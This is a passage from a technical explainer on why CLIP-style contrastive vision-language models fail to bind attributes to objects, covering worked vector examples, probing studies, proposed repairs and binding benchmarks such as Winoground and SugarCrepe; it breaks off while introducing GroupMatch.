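Suppose a score that ignores pairing gives an image of a red cube and a blue sphere a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the other 32,767 captions in a CLIP-sized batch, which are about unrelated things like dogs and kitchens. With k = 100, the right caption's term is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as large as each of the others. The loss for this image is ln(1 + 32,767/485,000,000), or about 0.00007, so learning the pairing could hardly lower it.

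If the batch also contained the swapped caption, it would tie with the right one at 0.30, and the loss for that image would rise to ln 2, or about 0.69. But if only one image in a thousand shared a batch with its swapped caption, ignoring the pairing would add about 0.0007 to the average loss. Vague and inaccurate web captions could easily add much more.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that CLIP can do well in training with a bag-of-words strategy. Koishigarina and colleagues say the encoders may learn pairings anyway, but training does not reward making them match between image and text. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) also attributes the weakness mainly to the contrastive objective, because standard training fills each batch at random. *ELIP* (2025) notes that developers use very large batches partly to make difficult comparisons more likely. One remedy is to fill batches with similar captions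 on purpose. Another is to change the loss, and *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports better binding from a loss that works with individual noun phrases.

### A worked example

The simplest way to build a vector for a scene is to add up one vector per feature. Suppose red, blue, green, cube and sphere each have their own entry in a list of five numbers. The image of a red cube and a blue sphere is then (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Its caption has the same vector, and so does the swapped caption, "a blue cube and a red sphere", so both have a cosine similarity of 1 with the image. The caption "a green cube and a blue sphere" shares only three of its four features with the image and scores 0.75. The score therefore drops when a colour is wrong, but not when two colours are swapped.

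To break the tie, we can add an entry for each pair of a colour and a shape, in the order red cube, red sphere, blue cube, blue sphere:

correct: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1)

swapped: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0)

The image matches the correct caption exactly, so their similarity is still 1. The swapped caption shares four entries with the image, and each vector has length √6, so its similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. If the pair entries have a weight of β instead of 1, the swapped caption scores 4/(4 + 2β²). Even a small weight breaks the tie, since the swapped caption scores 0.995 at β = 0.1.

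The new entries are the object code from the first section. A tensor-product representation produces them by multiplying each colour entry by each shape entry. If red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), cube is (1, 0) and sphere is (0, 1), the red cube becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the blue sphere becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). Their sum is (1, 0, 0, 1). The multiplication has to come before the sum. Adding first gives (1, 1) for the colours and (1, 1) for the shapes, so the product is (1, 1, 1, 1) for both scenes and the pairing is lost.

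The score can also lose the pairing when both encoders record it. Suppose the image encoder records the pairs in entries 5 to 8 and the text encoder records them in entries 9 to 12. The image's pair entries are then never multiplied by the caption's, so the two captions tie again.

| How the vectors are built | Correct caption | Swapped caption |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Features and pairs, in the same entries for image and text | 1.00 | 0.67 |
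| Features and pairs, in different entries for image and text | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first and third rows both produce ties, so CLIP's scores alone are not enough to tell them apart, but they need very different repairs. In the first row the encoders have to learn something new, whereas in the third it would be enough to move the text encoder's pair entries to the positions the image encoder uses for its own.

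### When typical colours favour the wrong pairing

A score that sums features can favour the wrong pairing, not just tie it with the right one. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP complete sentences such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. CLIP was right 93% of the time when the picture showed a single object. With two objects, it was right 1% of the time and gave the other object's colour 93% of the time, for example calling a lemon purple when it was next to an eggplant.

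For an image of a lemon and an eggplant, CLIP can score "purple lemon" above "yellow lemon". *When are Lemons Purple?* calls this concept association bias and explains it by what each caption leaves out. The word "lemon" already implies yellow, so "yellow lemon" covers only the lemon. "Purple lemon" also covers part of the eggplant, because purple is associated with eggplants.

The additive example reproduces this if we change the vectors so that "lemon" and "yellow" have a dot product of 0.5, as do "eggplant" and "purple". The image is the sum of all four vectors. Its cosine similarity is 0.87 with "purple lemon" and 0.71 with "yellow lemon". Both captions have the same dot product with the image, but the "yellow lemon" vector is longer because its two words point partly in the same direction, and cosine similarity divides by that length.

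If the overlaps are zero, the two captions tie at 0.71. Consistent with this, when Yamada and colleagues tested CLIP on generated images of fruit in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant, it gave the right colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time.

The bias depends on captions that describe only part of the image. Koishigarina and colleagues object to testing binding with such captions, because training a model to find the most complete description can make it score the wrong caption higher. In the additive example, "a yellow lemon and a purple eggplant" and its swapped version have the same sum, so they tie however strong the associations are. The experiment also compares captions for one image, whereas an evaluator of generated images usually compares images for one prompt. Given the prompt "a purple lemon", the additive score still ranks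 a picture of just a purple lemon above the picture of the lemon and eggplant.

The bias varied a great deal between models.

| Model | Right colour | Other object's colour |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1% | 93% |
| BLIP, image-text matching | 12% | 84% |
| BLIP-2 with the language model FlanT5 | 60% | 38% |
| OFA | 86% | 8% |

BLIP computes its matching score after the image and text interact, and OFA learned only by generating text. Yamada and colleagues conclude that contrastive training is largely responsible and that deeper interaction between image and text helps, but the models also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Learning to generate text doesn't guarantee correct binding either. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that newer generative models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL, do much worse when attributes repeat within a scene.

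Yamada and colleagues tried to repair this by adding a layer to CLIP that processes image and text together, and training it on questions about photographs. Accuracy on naturally coloured pairs rose from 1% to 35%. But accuracy on unnaturally coloured pairs fell from 44% to 22%, and most of the answers for those pairs were colours that were not in the picture. The gain on natural colours was misleading, because the model had apparently learned that lemons are yellow rather than how to check the colour of the lemon in the picture.

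### What CLIP's vectors contain

All these tests compare an image with a text, so they can't show whether the pairing is missing from the vectors or is present but encoded differently in the image and text vectors. Koishigarina and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by examining each encoder alone.

The experiments used three sets of scenes, each scene with two objects. The first set was a version of CLEVR with cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and the second was PUG:SPAR, with 32 kinds of animals. In PUG:SPAR, the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so a model could work out the attribute from the position. The third set, PUG:SPARE, was created to prevent this. It has 12 animals and eight colours, and colour is independent of position.

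Each object had its own linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. The probe for cubes, for example, was trained to predict the cube's colour from CLIP's vector for a scene. Training did not change CLIP itself. The test scenes contained combinations of two coloured objects that were absent from the probe's training data.

| Scenes | CLIP's choice between correct and swapped caption | Probe on image vector | Probe on text vector |
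|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% |

So CLIP's score performs close to chance on scenes where each of its vectors alone is enough to identify the right colour almost every time. This puts CLIP much closer to the last row of the worked example than to the first.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes' accuracy with a guessing rate of 12%, the chance of picking one of eight colours at random. But a probe that could detect which colours were in the scene, and not which object had which, would do much better. In CLEVR the two objects share a colour one time in eight. Otherwise the probe would have to guess between two colours, so it would be right about 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56% of the time.

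As a control, they reset CLIP's encoders to random values, trained them only to register which colours are present, and then trained probes on the resulting vectors. The probes reached 66% on image vectors and 85% on text vectors. Both figures are well below CLIP's, which supports the claim that CLIP's vectors hold more than a bag of features. But both are also above 56%, so the control encoders must have kept some of the pairing, which their training didn't penalize.

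In later work, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, the same group (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that probes could identify objects 71% of the time from an untrained image encoder and 60% of the time from an untrained text encoder, against 96% and 100% for CLIP. A long vector computed from an image retains a lot about the image, even if the network is untrained. This calls for similar caution, because a successful probe shows that information is available but not that the model uses it.

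A second experiment is less open to this objection. Koishigarina and colleagues adapted the conjunction search that Campbell and colleagues had used to test multimodal models. Each picture contains green spheres and red cubes, and the task is to tell whether it also contains one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vector was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. An untrained network stayed at chance, as did CLIP's own similarity scores for captions with and without the red sphere.

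As the number of objects in the CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes' accuracy stayed above 80%. A caption already gives each object its own words, but the image encoder has to separate the objects itself.

*TIE* (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale inside CLIP's text encoder. On standard measures of similarity between the final word vectors, scores for related attribute-object pairs overlapped heavily with scores for unrelated ones, but attention in the encoder's first layer tracked which attribute went with which object.

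### Recovering the pairing with a linear map

If the two encoders store the pairing in different places, a fixed transformation of one vector might bring them together. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced the usual score with

score(image, text) = v_image · (A v_text)

where A is a square matrix. It begins as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and training adjusts it with CLIP's own contrastive loss while both encoders stay frozen. Each batch includes swapped captions. For the largest CLIP model they used, A has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 428 million in CLIP itself.

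| Scenes | CLIP | With the linear map | Fully fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% | 100% |

These results cover choices between the correct and swapped caption for held-out combinations, so the first column differs slightly from the earlier figures. The map also helped the model pick the right caption from all the captions in the set, raising the share of correct picks on PUG:SPARE from 6% to 90%.

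One way to test whether the map aligns the pairing is to compare the weights of the image probes with those of the text probes, which would be similar if both encoders stored "the cube is red" in the same direction. The cosine similarity between the weights was between 0.09 and 0.20 before the map was applied and between 0.65 and 0.78 afterward.

The experiments also test the random-batch explanation. If the ordinary loss fails to teach pairing because swapped captions rarely appear in the same batch as the original, it should work on datasets where they often do. CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured objects, so a batch of several hundred scenes will usually include the swapped version of a given scene. On CLEVR, the map reached 95% accuracy even without deliberately added swapped captions. On PUG:SPARE, which has 3,696 combinations, leaving out the added captions lowered accuracy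 from 94% to 90%.

The difference was bigger on some tests when the maps were trained on photographs from COCO, a large captioned collection. On a two-way test of attributes in real photographs, CLIP scored 63%, a map trained without altered captions scored 64%, and one trained with them scored 69%. On another benchmark's swapped captions, CLIP scored 62%, the map trained without altered captions scored 69%, and the one trained with them scored 74%. The gains from altered captions fit the random-batch explanation, but something else in the COCO training evidently helped too, since the map trained without them also beat CLIP on the second benchmark.

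The results on photographs are also a reason for caution about the 95%. A gain from 63% to 69% is far from solving the problem, and the map trained on COCO also lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet pictures from 56% to 46%.

The map's more serious limit is that it fails on new pairs. In the main experiments, it could be tested on "brown cube and blue sphere", but it had seen other brown cubes in training. A stricter version left brown cubes out of training entirely. The map was then right 1.3% of the time, and even a fully fine-tuned CLIP was right only 0.25% of the time. Both did worse than guessing, presumably because they had learned to favour pairs they had seen. When Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the same data so that every pair occurred in training, accuracy returned to 94%.

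### Why new pairs fail

Uselis and colleagues looked for the reason in the structure of CLIP's vectors. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red lion, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain it, and did the same for each feature. Then they tested how well sums of these averages reproduce the vectors of whole scenes.

On PUG:SPARE, sums of feature vectors explained 84% of the variance in CLIP's text vectors and 71% in its image vectors. Sums of object vectors explained 92% and 84%. Most of a CLIP vector is therefore a bag of features, and roughly another tenth depends on how the features combine. That tenth corresponds to the pair entries in the worked example.

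Subtracting the feature vectors left probes barely able to tell which features were in the scene (5% to 6%), but they still identified the objects 85% of the time from images and 99% of the time from text. Subtracting the object vectors destroyed the probes' ability to identify either features or objects. These results explain why the earlier probes succeeded.

In the worked example, a simple rule produces the pair entries by multiplying colour by shape. Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP follows any such rule. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its features, then tested them on scenes made up entirely of new objects. The predicted vectors usually showed the right features, with more than 80% accuracy once training covered over 30% of the possible objects. But the predicted image vectors showed the right objects less than 20% of the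 time, regardless of the network's size or the share of the data used for training.

CLIP seems to learn a separate code for each combination. The image and text encoders may then produce matching codes for combinations that were common in training, but share no rule for the rest. That would explain why the linear map fails on the brown cube. Uselis and colleagues note that complexity here is relative to the kinds of predictor they tried, and their data are mostly synthetic.

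### The argument that no such vector space can work

Kang and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that the fault lies in the geometry of CLIP and that no training could remove it. They assume ideal encoders, which place every image and text at the best possible point on the unit sphere, and ask whether a good arrangement exists.

In their notation, i(x) is the vector for an image of object x, i(x_a) is the vector for an image of x with attribute a, and t(x) is the vector for the text "x". They set four conditions.

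- **Content.** An image of x and y is closer to the text "x" than to the text for an absent object z. Two images of the same object with different attributes are closer to each other than to an image of a different object.
- **Binding.** Changing an object's attribute changes its vector. An image of x with attribute a is closer to the text "a" than an image of x with attribute b is. And the correct and swapped images have different vectors: i(x_a, y_b) · i(x_b, y_a) < 1.
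- **Space.** Images that differ in where the objects are have different vectors, and those with the same arrangement are closer together.
- **Negation.** "Not x" is far from "x" and from images of x, and two negated texts are closer together than the two plain ones.

They claim a space that meets the condition on content cannot meet any of the other three. Their proof for binding has two parts. The first is a superposition lemma, by which an image of two objects must lie midway between the images of each object alone.

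1. The condition on content requires i(x, y) to be closer to x and y than to absent objects. The proof turns this into an optimization: choose the unit vector i(x, y) that maximizes its similarity to i(x) and i(y) minus its similarities to all other objects.
2. Adding and subtracting i(x) and i(y) shows that this is the same as maximizing i(x, y) · (2i(x) + 2i(y) − S), where S is the sum of the vectors of all objects.
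3. The proof assumes that S is about zero, because the object vectors point in all directions.
4. The unit vector with the largest dot product with 2i(x) + 2i(y) is the one that points the same way. So i(x, y) is i(x) + i(y), scaled to length 1.

The second part adds the attributes. Images of a red car and a black car must stay close together, so each is represented as a small change from a typical car: i(x_a) = (1 − δ)i(x) + v, where δ is small. The image of the red car must also be closer to the word "red", so Kang and colleagues set v = p·t(a), a step of size p towards that word. Because i(x_a) must have length 1, δ and the angle between i(x) and t(a) determine p. For objects with no special link to the colour, such as a car and a ball, the angle is the same, and so is p.

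By the superposition lemma, the image of a red car and a black ball then points in the direction

(1 − δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p·t(a) + q·t(b)

where q is the step for black. Nothing in this expression depends on which object has which colour, so a black car and a red ball give the same vector. This is the tie from the worked example.

### Premises a trained model need not meet

If every vector is a sum of object vectors and attribute vectors, no score based on those vectors can depend on which attribute goes with which object. But a trained model doesn't have to satisfy the premises used to derive this additive form.

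The optimization in step 1 is stricter than the inequality condition it comes from. A whole region of the sphere can satisfy the condition, but the optimization allows only one point, and contrastive training doesn't force a model to reach that point.

The assumption in step 3 is also doubtful. The sum S is zero if the object vectors are perfectly evenly spread. If they are independent random directions, their average is near zero but their sum isn't. The sum of a thousand random unit vectors has a length of about √1000, or 32, so the term dropped in the proof would be larger than 2i(x) + 2i(y), which has a length of about 2.8. Real CLIP vectors are not evenly spread either. Kang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that they cluster in certain directions.

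This matters less than it might, because Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's scene vectors are roughly sums of object vectors. The proof's decisive premise is the one about attributes, v = p·t(a), which assumes that "red" changes a car in exactly the same way as it changes a ball. That rules out pair entries from the start. Kang and colleagues also tested v with random noise added, and found that the correct and swapped images still had a similarity of about 1. But their condition only requires a similarity below 1, and a model that binds would add a consistent component for each pair, not noise.

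The worked example satisfies both conditions if each shape entry has a weight of 2, each colour and pair entry has a weight of 1, and a single word is represented by its own entry. Two cubes of different colours then have a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67, and a cube and a sphere of the same colour have 1/6, or 0.17, as the condition on content requires. An image of a cube and a sphere has a similarity of 0.58 with the word "cube" and 0 with "cone". A red cube is closer to the word "red" than a blue cube is. The correct and swapped images have a similarity of 10/12, or 0.83, so their vectors differ. The proof therefore shows that additive vectors cannot bind, but it doesn't extend to all unit vectors compared by cosine similarity.

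Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects, using cosine similarity as CLIP does. They then tested the encoders on objects whose combination of features had never occurred in training. The models recognized both the features and the objects almost perfectly once training covered enough of the possible objects: about half when there were 400, and about 30% to 40% when there were 2,500 or more. The models that generalized best were also those whose vectors fitted a formula with products of features. The same formula, applied to CLIP, recovered features but almost no objects.

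Unlike CLIP, these models were trained on queries about whole objects as well as single features, and the wrong answers included objects with exchanged attributes. In the main experiments, both encoders also took sequences of symbols as input, though encoders trained on pixels gave similar results. The experiments show that two separate encoders can bind attributes to objects, but not whether they would learn to do so from ordinary web captions.

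An earlier impossibility argument has the same weakness to a greater degree. *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) requires every true description of an image to have a similarity of exactly 1 with that image. The embeddings of all true descriptions must then lie on one line, which quickly leads to a contradiction. Brody notes that this is a limiting case and leaves open what happens if true descriptions only have to score close to 1.

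### Where the two accounts conflict

Koishigarina and colleagues and Kang and colleagues agree that CLIP's standard score barely reflects pairing, but they disagree about the remedy. Kang and colleagues write that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's vectors would still not give the space the desired properties. The linear map is a re-projection, and it raised accuracy from near chance to about 95% on controlled scenes, so their claim of impossibility is wrong on this point. Uselis and colleagues also explicitly reject it.

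The measurements are compatible. To support their claim, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and separately trained a small network to score its vectors. Both stayed near chance, but they were tested on spatial relations such as "left of", not on binding. Even on spatial relations the failure isn't general, because a linear map that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on spatial captions improved from 31% to 54% on one of the same benchmarks.

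CLIP's vectors are mostly sums of features, and the linear map helps little on real photographs and fails on pairs it has not seen. In practice, a developer who uses unmodified CLIP as an evaluator still has the problem that Kang and colleagues describe, even though their proof does not show that it is unavoidable.

### Keeping a map of similarities

Kang and colleagues propose a repair that does not depend on their proof. CLIP's encoders produce a vector for every word piece of the caption and every patch of the image, but the standard score uses only one summary vector from each side. The repair keeps all the vectors and computes the cosine similarity of each word piece with each patch, which gives a table of 30 rows and 197 columns (196 patches and one summary of the whole image). Kang and colleagues call this table a dense cosine similarity map.

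Suppose an image has just two patches, the first showing a red cube and the second a blue sphere, and each word matches only the patch it describes.

| Correct caption | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Swapped caption | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | blue | 0 | 1 |
| cube | 1 | 0 | cube | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | red | 1 | 0 |
| sphere | 0 | 1 | sphere | 0 | 1 |

Each colour matches the same patch as the noun after it in the correct caption, but the other patch in the swapped caption. Both tables add up to 4, so the totals would tie again, and the captions differ only in which patches the words match. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network, a type often used to recognize patterns in images, to turn the table into a score. Its input is the table, not the image or the caption. For relation words such as "above", which match no particular patch,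 they replace the row with a fixed random pattern that serves as a label.

They trained it on about 20,000 examples, including swapped ones. The table below shows the version trained on COCO.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Dense map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Pairs of fruits and vegetables | 50% | 63% | 96% |
| Attributes in photographs | 50% | 62% | 68% |

The dense map did better than CLIP on all three tests, but its 40% on simple coloured shapes is still poor. A CLIP model fine-tuned on altered captions did better on photographs, with 72%. The repair also made single objects harder to recognize, and accuracy at naming flowers fell from 68% to 44%.

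One reason for the modest gains may be that real maps are much messier than the two-patch table. Kang and colleagues found that words often have low similarity with the very patches that show what they describe, so the network has to learn an inverted pattern. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) reports that attribute words often match patches of the wrong object, as when "red" matches the cylinder instead of the cube. CLIP's text encoder mixes information from the surrounding words into the vector for "red". *ABE-CLIP* therefore adjusts the word vectors before comparing them with the patches, moving each object's vector towards its own attribute and away from the others. It first has to extract the attribute-object pairs from the caption with a separate language-processing tool.

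## Testing whether an evaluator binds

The simplest binding test is the two-caption test that Koishigarina and colleagues gave CLIP, in which an evaluator must score an image's correct caption above the same caption with its attributes swapped. The test is easy to build because a program or a language model can write the swapped caption. But an evaluator can also pass because the correct caption sounds more natural, whatever the image shows. A crossed test prevents this by adding a second image that the swapped caption describes. An evaluator that always prefers the same caption then gets one of the two images wrong.

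### Winoground's three scores

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known crossed test. Four experts wrote its 400 items and illustrated them with stock photographs. Each item has two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug".

Let s(C, I) be the evaluator's score for caption C and image I, where C₁ describes I₁ and C₂ describes I₂. Winoground has three measures. An item passes a measure only if all of that measure's inequalities hold.

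| Measure | What the evaluator must do | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | Pick the right caption for each image | s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₂, I₁) and s(C₂, I₂) > s(C₁, I₂) |
| Image score | Pick the right image for each caption | s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₂) and s(C₂, I₂) > s(C₂, I₁) |
| Group score | Do both | All four |

With random scores, the text score and the image score each require two independent comparisons to come out right, so chance for each is 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. The group score requires all four comparisons to come out right, which happens exactly when both correct pairs outscore both wrong pairs. Four numbers can be ranked in 24 ways, and the correct pairs take the top two places in 2 × 2 = 4 of them, so chance is 4/24, or 16.7%. This is higher than 1/16 because the four comparisons reuse the same four numbers and so are not independent.

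Here is one item with four invented scores.

| | Image 1: red cube, blue sphere | Image 2: blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| "a red cube and a blue sphere" | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| "a blue cube and a red sphere" | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In each column, the right caption scores higher, so the item passes the text score. But in the second row, the wrong image gets 0.26 and the right one 0.24, so the item fails the image score and therefore the group score. A developer who used this evaluator to choose an image for the second prompt would get the swapped one.

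### Preferences that drown out the pairing

The trouble in this example is that image 1 scores higher on average, perhaps because it is sharper. Any four scores can be split into an average m, a preference a for the first caption, a preference b for the first image, and an effect g of the pairing:

s(C₁, I₁) = m + a + b + g

s(C₁, I₂) = m + a − b − g

s(C₂, I₁) = m − a + b − g

s(C₂, I₂) = m − a − b + g

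In the example, m = 0.26, a = 0.01, b = 0.03 and g = 0.02. Most of the terms cancel when we put these expressions into the inequalities, so an item passes the text score when g is greater than |a|, the image score when g is greater than |b|, and the group score when g is greater than both. The evaluator above registers the pairing, but it fails the image and group scores because its bias toward one image is stronger.

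This also explains how an evaluator can do worse than chance.

| Evaluator | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Exact bag-of-features score | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong preference for one image, plus slight noise | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong preference for one caption, plus slight noise | 0% | 25% | 0% |

A bag-of-features score always ties, so it never satisfies the strict inequalities.

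In 2022, CLIP had a text score of 31%, an image score of 11% and a group score of 8%. These scores are closest to the third row. None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested beat chance on the group score. The best reached 14.5%, while crowdworkers who saw one image and one caption at a time reached 85.5%. Most models had a group score of zero when both photographs came from the same series, which suggests that they preferred one image regardless of the caption, or one caption regardless of the image.

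Later models do far better. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) measured a group score of 70% for GPT-4.1, using VQAScore to turn its answers into numbers. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the best evaluators could probably now score well above 70%.

Winoground is a poor measure of attribute binding. It counts 141 items as object swaps and 233 as relation swaps, but the second category mixes adjectives with verbs and prepositions. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) found in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that only 171 of the 400 items test composition without some other complication. Of the rest, 38 depend on small or blurry details, and CLIP's group score on them was zero. Others require outside knowledge, such as the fact that lizards are cold-blooded. In a few, both captions arguably fit both images, so even a perfect judge who saw one image-caption pair at a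 time could fail.

These complications do not explain all the failures. CLIP did much better on items whose captions use the same words with different meanings, as with "banana split", than on the 171 straightforward ones. When Diwan and colleagues had CLIP search all 800 images for each caption's match, it ranked the right image first 33% of the time and in the top two 54% of the time. We would expect this jump if CLIP often found the right item but could not distinguish between its two images.

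### Larger tests with one image

Crossed items are slow to make by hand, so the next benchmarks again used one image and changed only the caption. A hard negative is a wrong caption that differs from the right one in a single detail.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) from photographs with labelled objects. It has 28,748 attribute swaps and 23,937 relation swaps, each with two captions to choose from. They cropped each photograph to the area around the two objects to reduce interference from others. A third part shuffles the words of ordinary captions and offers five versions of each, so chance is 20%. On attribute swaps, CLIP scored 62%, FLAVA 73%, X-VLM 87% and BLIP 88%. If these scores are taken at face value, X-VLM and BLIP had largely solved the problem.

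*CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) varied the length of the caption. One part of the benchmark has 17,553 image-text pairs and 183,855 wrong captions. Each true caption mentions 4 to 12 elements (objects, attributes and relations). The wrong captions replace one element, swap two of the same kind, or add a negation. Models scored well above chance on short captions, but as captions grew longer, their accuracy fell almost to chance on replacements and below chance on swaps.

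Another part checks whether a caption's combinations of words occurred in a model's training data. Models trained on LAION-400M scored up to 12 percentage points lower when a combination was new. This is consistent with CLIP's failure on the brown cube, though the new combinations included relations as well as attributes.

CREPE's swapped captions are noisy. Human raters who checked a sample for Ma and colleagues judged only about 70% of the swapped and negated captions to be properly made. An evaluator that bound attributes perfectly would still lose points on the rest.

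### Passing without looking at the image

A deeper problem is that a reader can sometimes pick the correct caption without seeing the photograph. In one of ARO's own examples of an attribute swap, the correct caption is "the crouched cat and the open door", and the wrong one is "the open cat and the crouched door".

*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters by giving existing benchmarks to two models that never receive the image. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other model checks grammar. Each chose the caption it scored highest. Their accuracy is a blind baseline, which shows how well the correct caption can be identified from the text alone. The table compares the better of the two with the best of 17 CLIP models on each task.

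| Task | Best text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, swapped attributes | 83% | 63% |
| ARO, swapped relations | 62% | 54% |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 74% | 45% |
| CREPE, replaced elements | 44% | 28% |
| CREPE, swapped elements | 71% | 33% |
| CREPE, negation | 66% | 31% |

The text-only models won on nine of the ten tasks in the comparison. The exception was a test of replaced objects from a third benchmark, VL-CheckList.

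BLIP's 88% on ARO's attribute swaps looks much less impressive beside the 83% scored by a baseline that never sees the photographs. The benchmark therefore can't establish whether BLIP used them. CLIP's 62% is less likely to come from judging captions by plausibility alone, because a model that did so should have scored higher.

To build a fairer test, Hsieh and colleagues took captioned COCO photographs and told ChatGPT to make each caption wrong while keeping it grammatical and sensible. People then removed rewrites that still described the image correctly, such as one that changed "child" to "girl" when the child was a girl.

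The last stage balanced the captions statistically. For each item, it used Vera to measure how much more plausible the right caption was than the wrong one, and the other model to measure how much more grammatical it was. These two differences placed the item in a cell of a 100 × 100 grid. In the opposite cell, both differences were reversed. The stage kept the same number of items from each cell in a pair, so if one cell had 30 items and its opposite had 10, it kept 10 from each.

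The resulting benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items.

| Alteration | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1,652 | 788 | 1,406 |
| Swap | 246 | 666 | none |
| Add | 2,062 | 692 | none |

On attribute swaps, Vera scored 49.4% and the grammar model 50%, which confirms that the balancing worked. But because the same two models had selected the items, these scores are not independent evidence that the text contains no clues to the answer. A stronger language model might find clues that these two missed, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that biases could remain.

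The 17 CLIP models scored between 50% and 75% on attribute swaps, while people scored 100%. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP recognized 91% of replaced objects and 80% of replaced attributes but only 64% of swapped attributes. We would expect this pattern from a score that depends mostly on which features are present.

BLIP and X-VLM scored 88% and 87% on ARO but 76% and 74% on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, while CLIP scored about the same on both. The captions in the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, but we would expect this drop if some of the success on ARO came from the text.

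Contrastive models have improved modestly since then. The best one in *No Hard Negatives Required* scored 79% on attribute swaps, compared with 72% for the standard SigLIP model it was built from. Some models trained on altered captions do well on this test but poorly on others, and the paper calls SugarCrepe "hackable" too.

### Requiring two correct captions to win

A SugarCrepe item has only one correct caption, so an evaluator could pass because it favours that wording. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) added a second correct caption with the same meaning in different words. For example, "a tractor and two boats beside the water" might become "couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The wrong caption puts them "far from the water", and shares more words with the first correct caption than the second correct caption does.

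If P₁ and P₂ are the correct captions and N is the wrong one, an evaluator passes only if

s(P₁, I) > s(N, I) and s(P₂, I) > s(N, I)

An evaluator that scores at random ranks the wrong caption lowest of the three 33% of the time. A language model wrote the second correct caption for each item, and two experts corrected these captions. The benchmark has 4,757 items, including 666 attribute swaps, the same number as SugarCrepe. It leaves out additions because it also has a text-only task, and without the image a reader can't tell from two correct captions whether an added object is wrong.

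The extra requirement changes which models look good on attribute swaps.

| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 33% |
| CLIP | 65% | 45% |
| ALBEF | 69% | 37% |
| X-VLM | 74% | 37% |
| BLIP | 76% | 61% |

ALBEF and X-VLM beat CLIP on SugarCrepe but fall below it, almost to chance, when two correct captions, P₁ and P₂, must both outrank the incorrect caption, N. Some of these failures may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than binding errors. If a model ranks P₁ above N but N above P₂, it has distinguished the two pairings in one wording, but a lower score for the other wording may have outweighed the difference. Either weakness is a problem for an evaluator of generated images, since users phrase the same request in many ways.

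In the text-only task, P₁ and P₂ must be more similar to each other than either is to N. CLIP's text encoder met this condition for 33% of attribute swaps, which is chance, while people met it for 93%. The probes showed that CLIP's text vectors do contain the pairing, but their similarity seems to depend more on shared wording.

The best contrastive model in *No Hard Negatives Required* scored 66% on the attribute swaps with images, compared with 56% for standard SigLIP and 97% for people. There is less evidence for multimodal language models. *No Hard Negatives Required* also connected two image encoders to a language model and used VQAScore. With the better encoder, accuracy on object and attribute swaps together was 58%, compared with 55% for the encoder's own similarity score. These are small models, so the result is weak evidence about the leading ones.

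*Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) tested GPT-4o and other models by putting all three captions in one prompt. A model that can compare captions side by side has an easier task than an evaluator that must score each image-prompt pair separately.

### Whether the group score is too strict

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score makes models look worse than they are. They propose GroupMatch, which considers every way of pairing the images in an item with its captions, one to one, and asks whether the correct pairing has the highest total. With two images and two captions, an item passes when

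s(C₁, I₁) + s(C₂, I₂) > s(C₁, I₂) + s(C₂, I₁)

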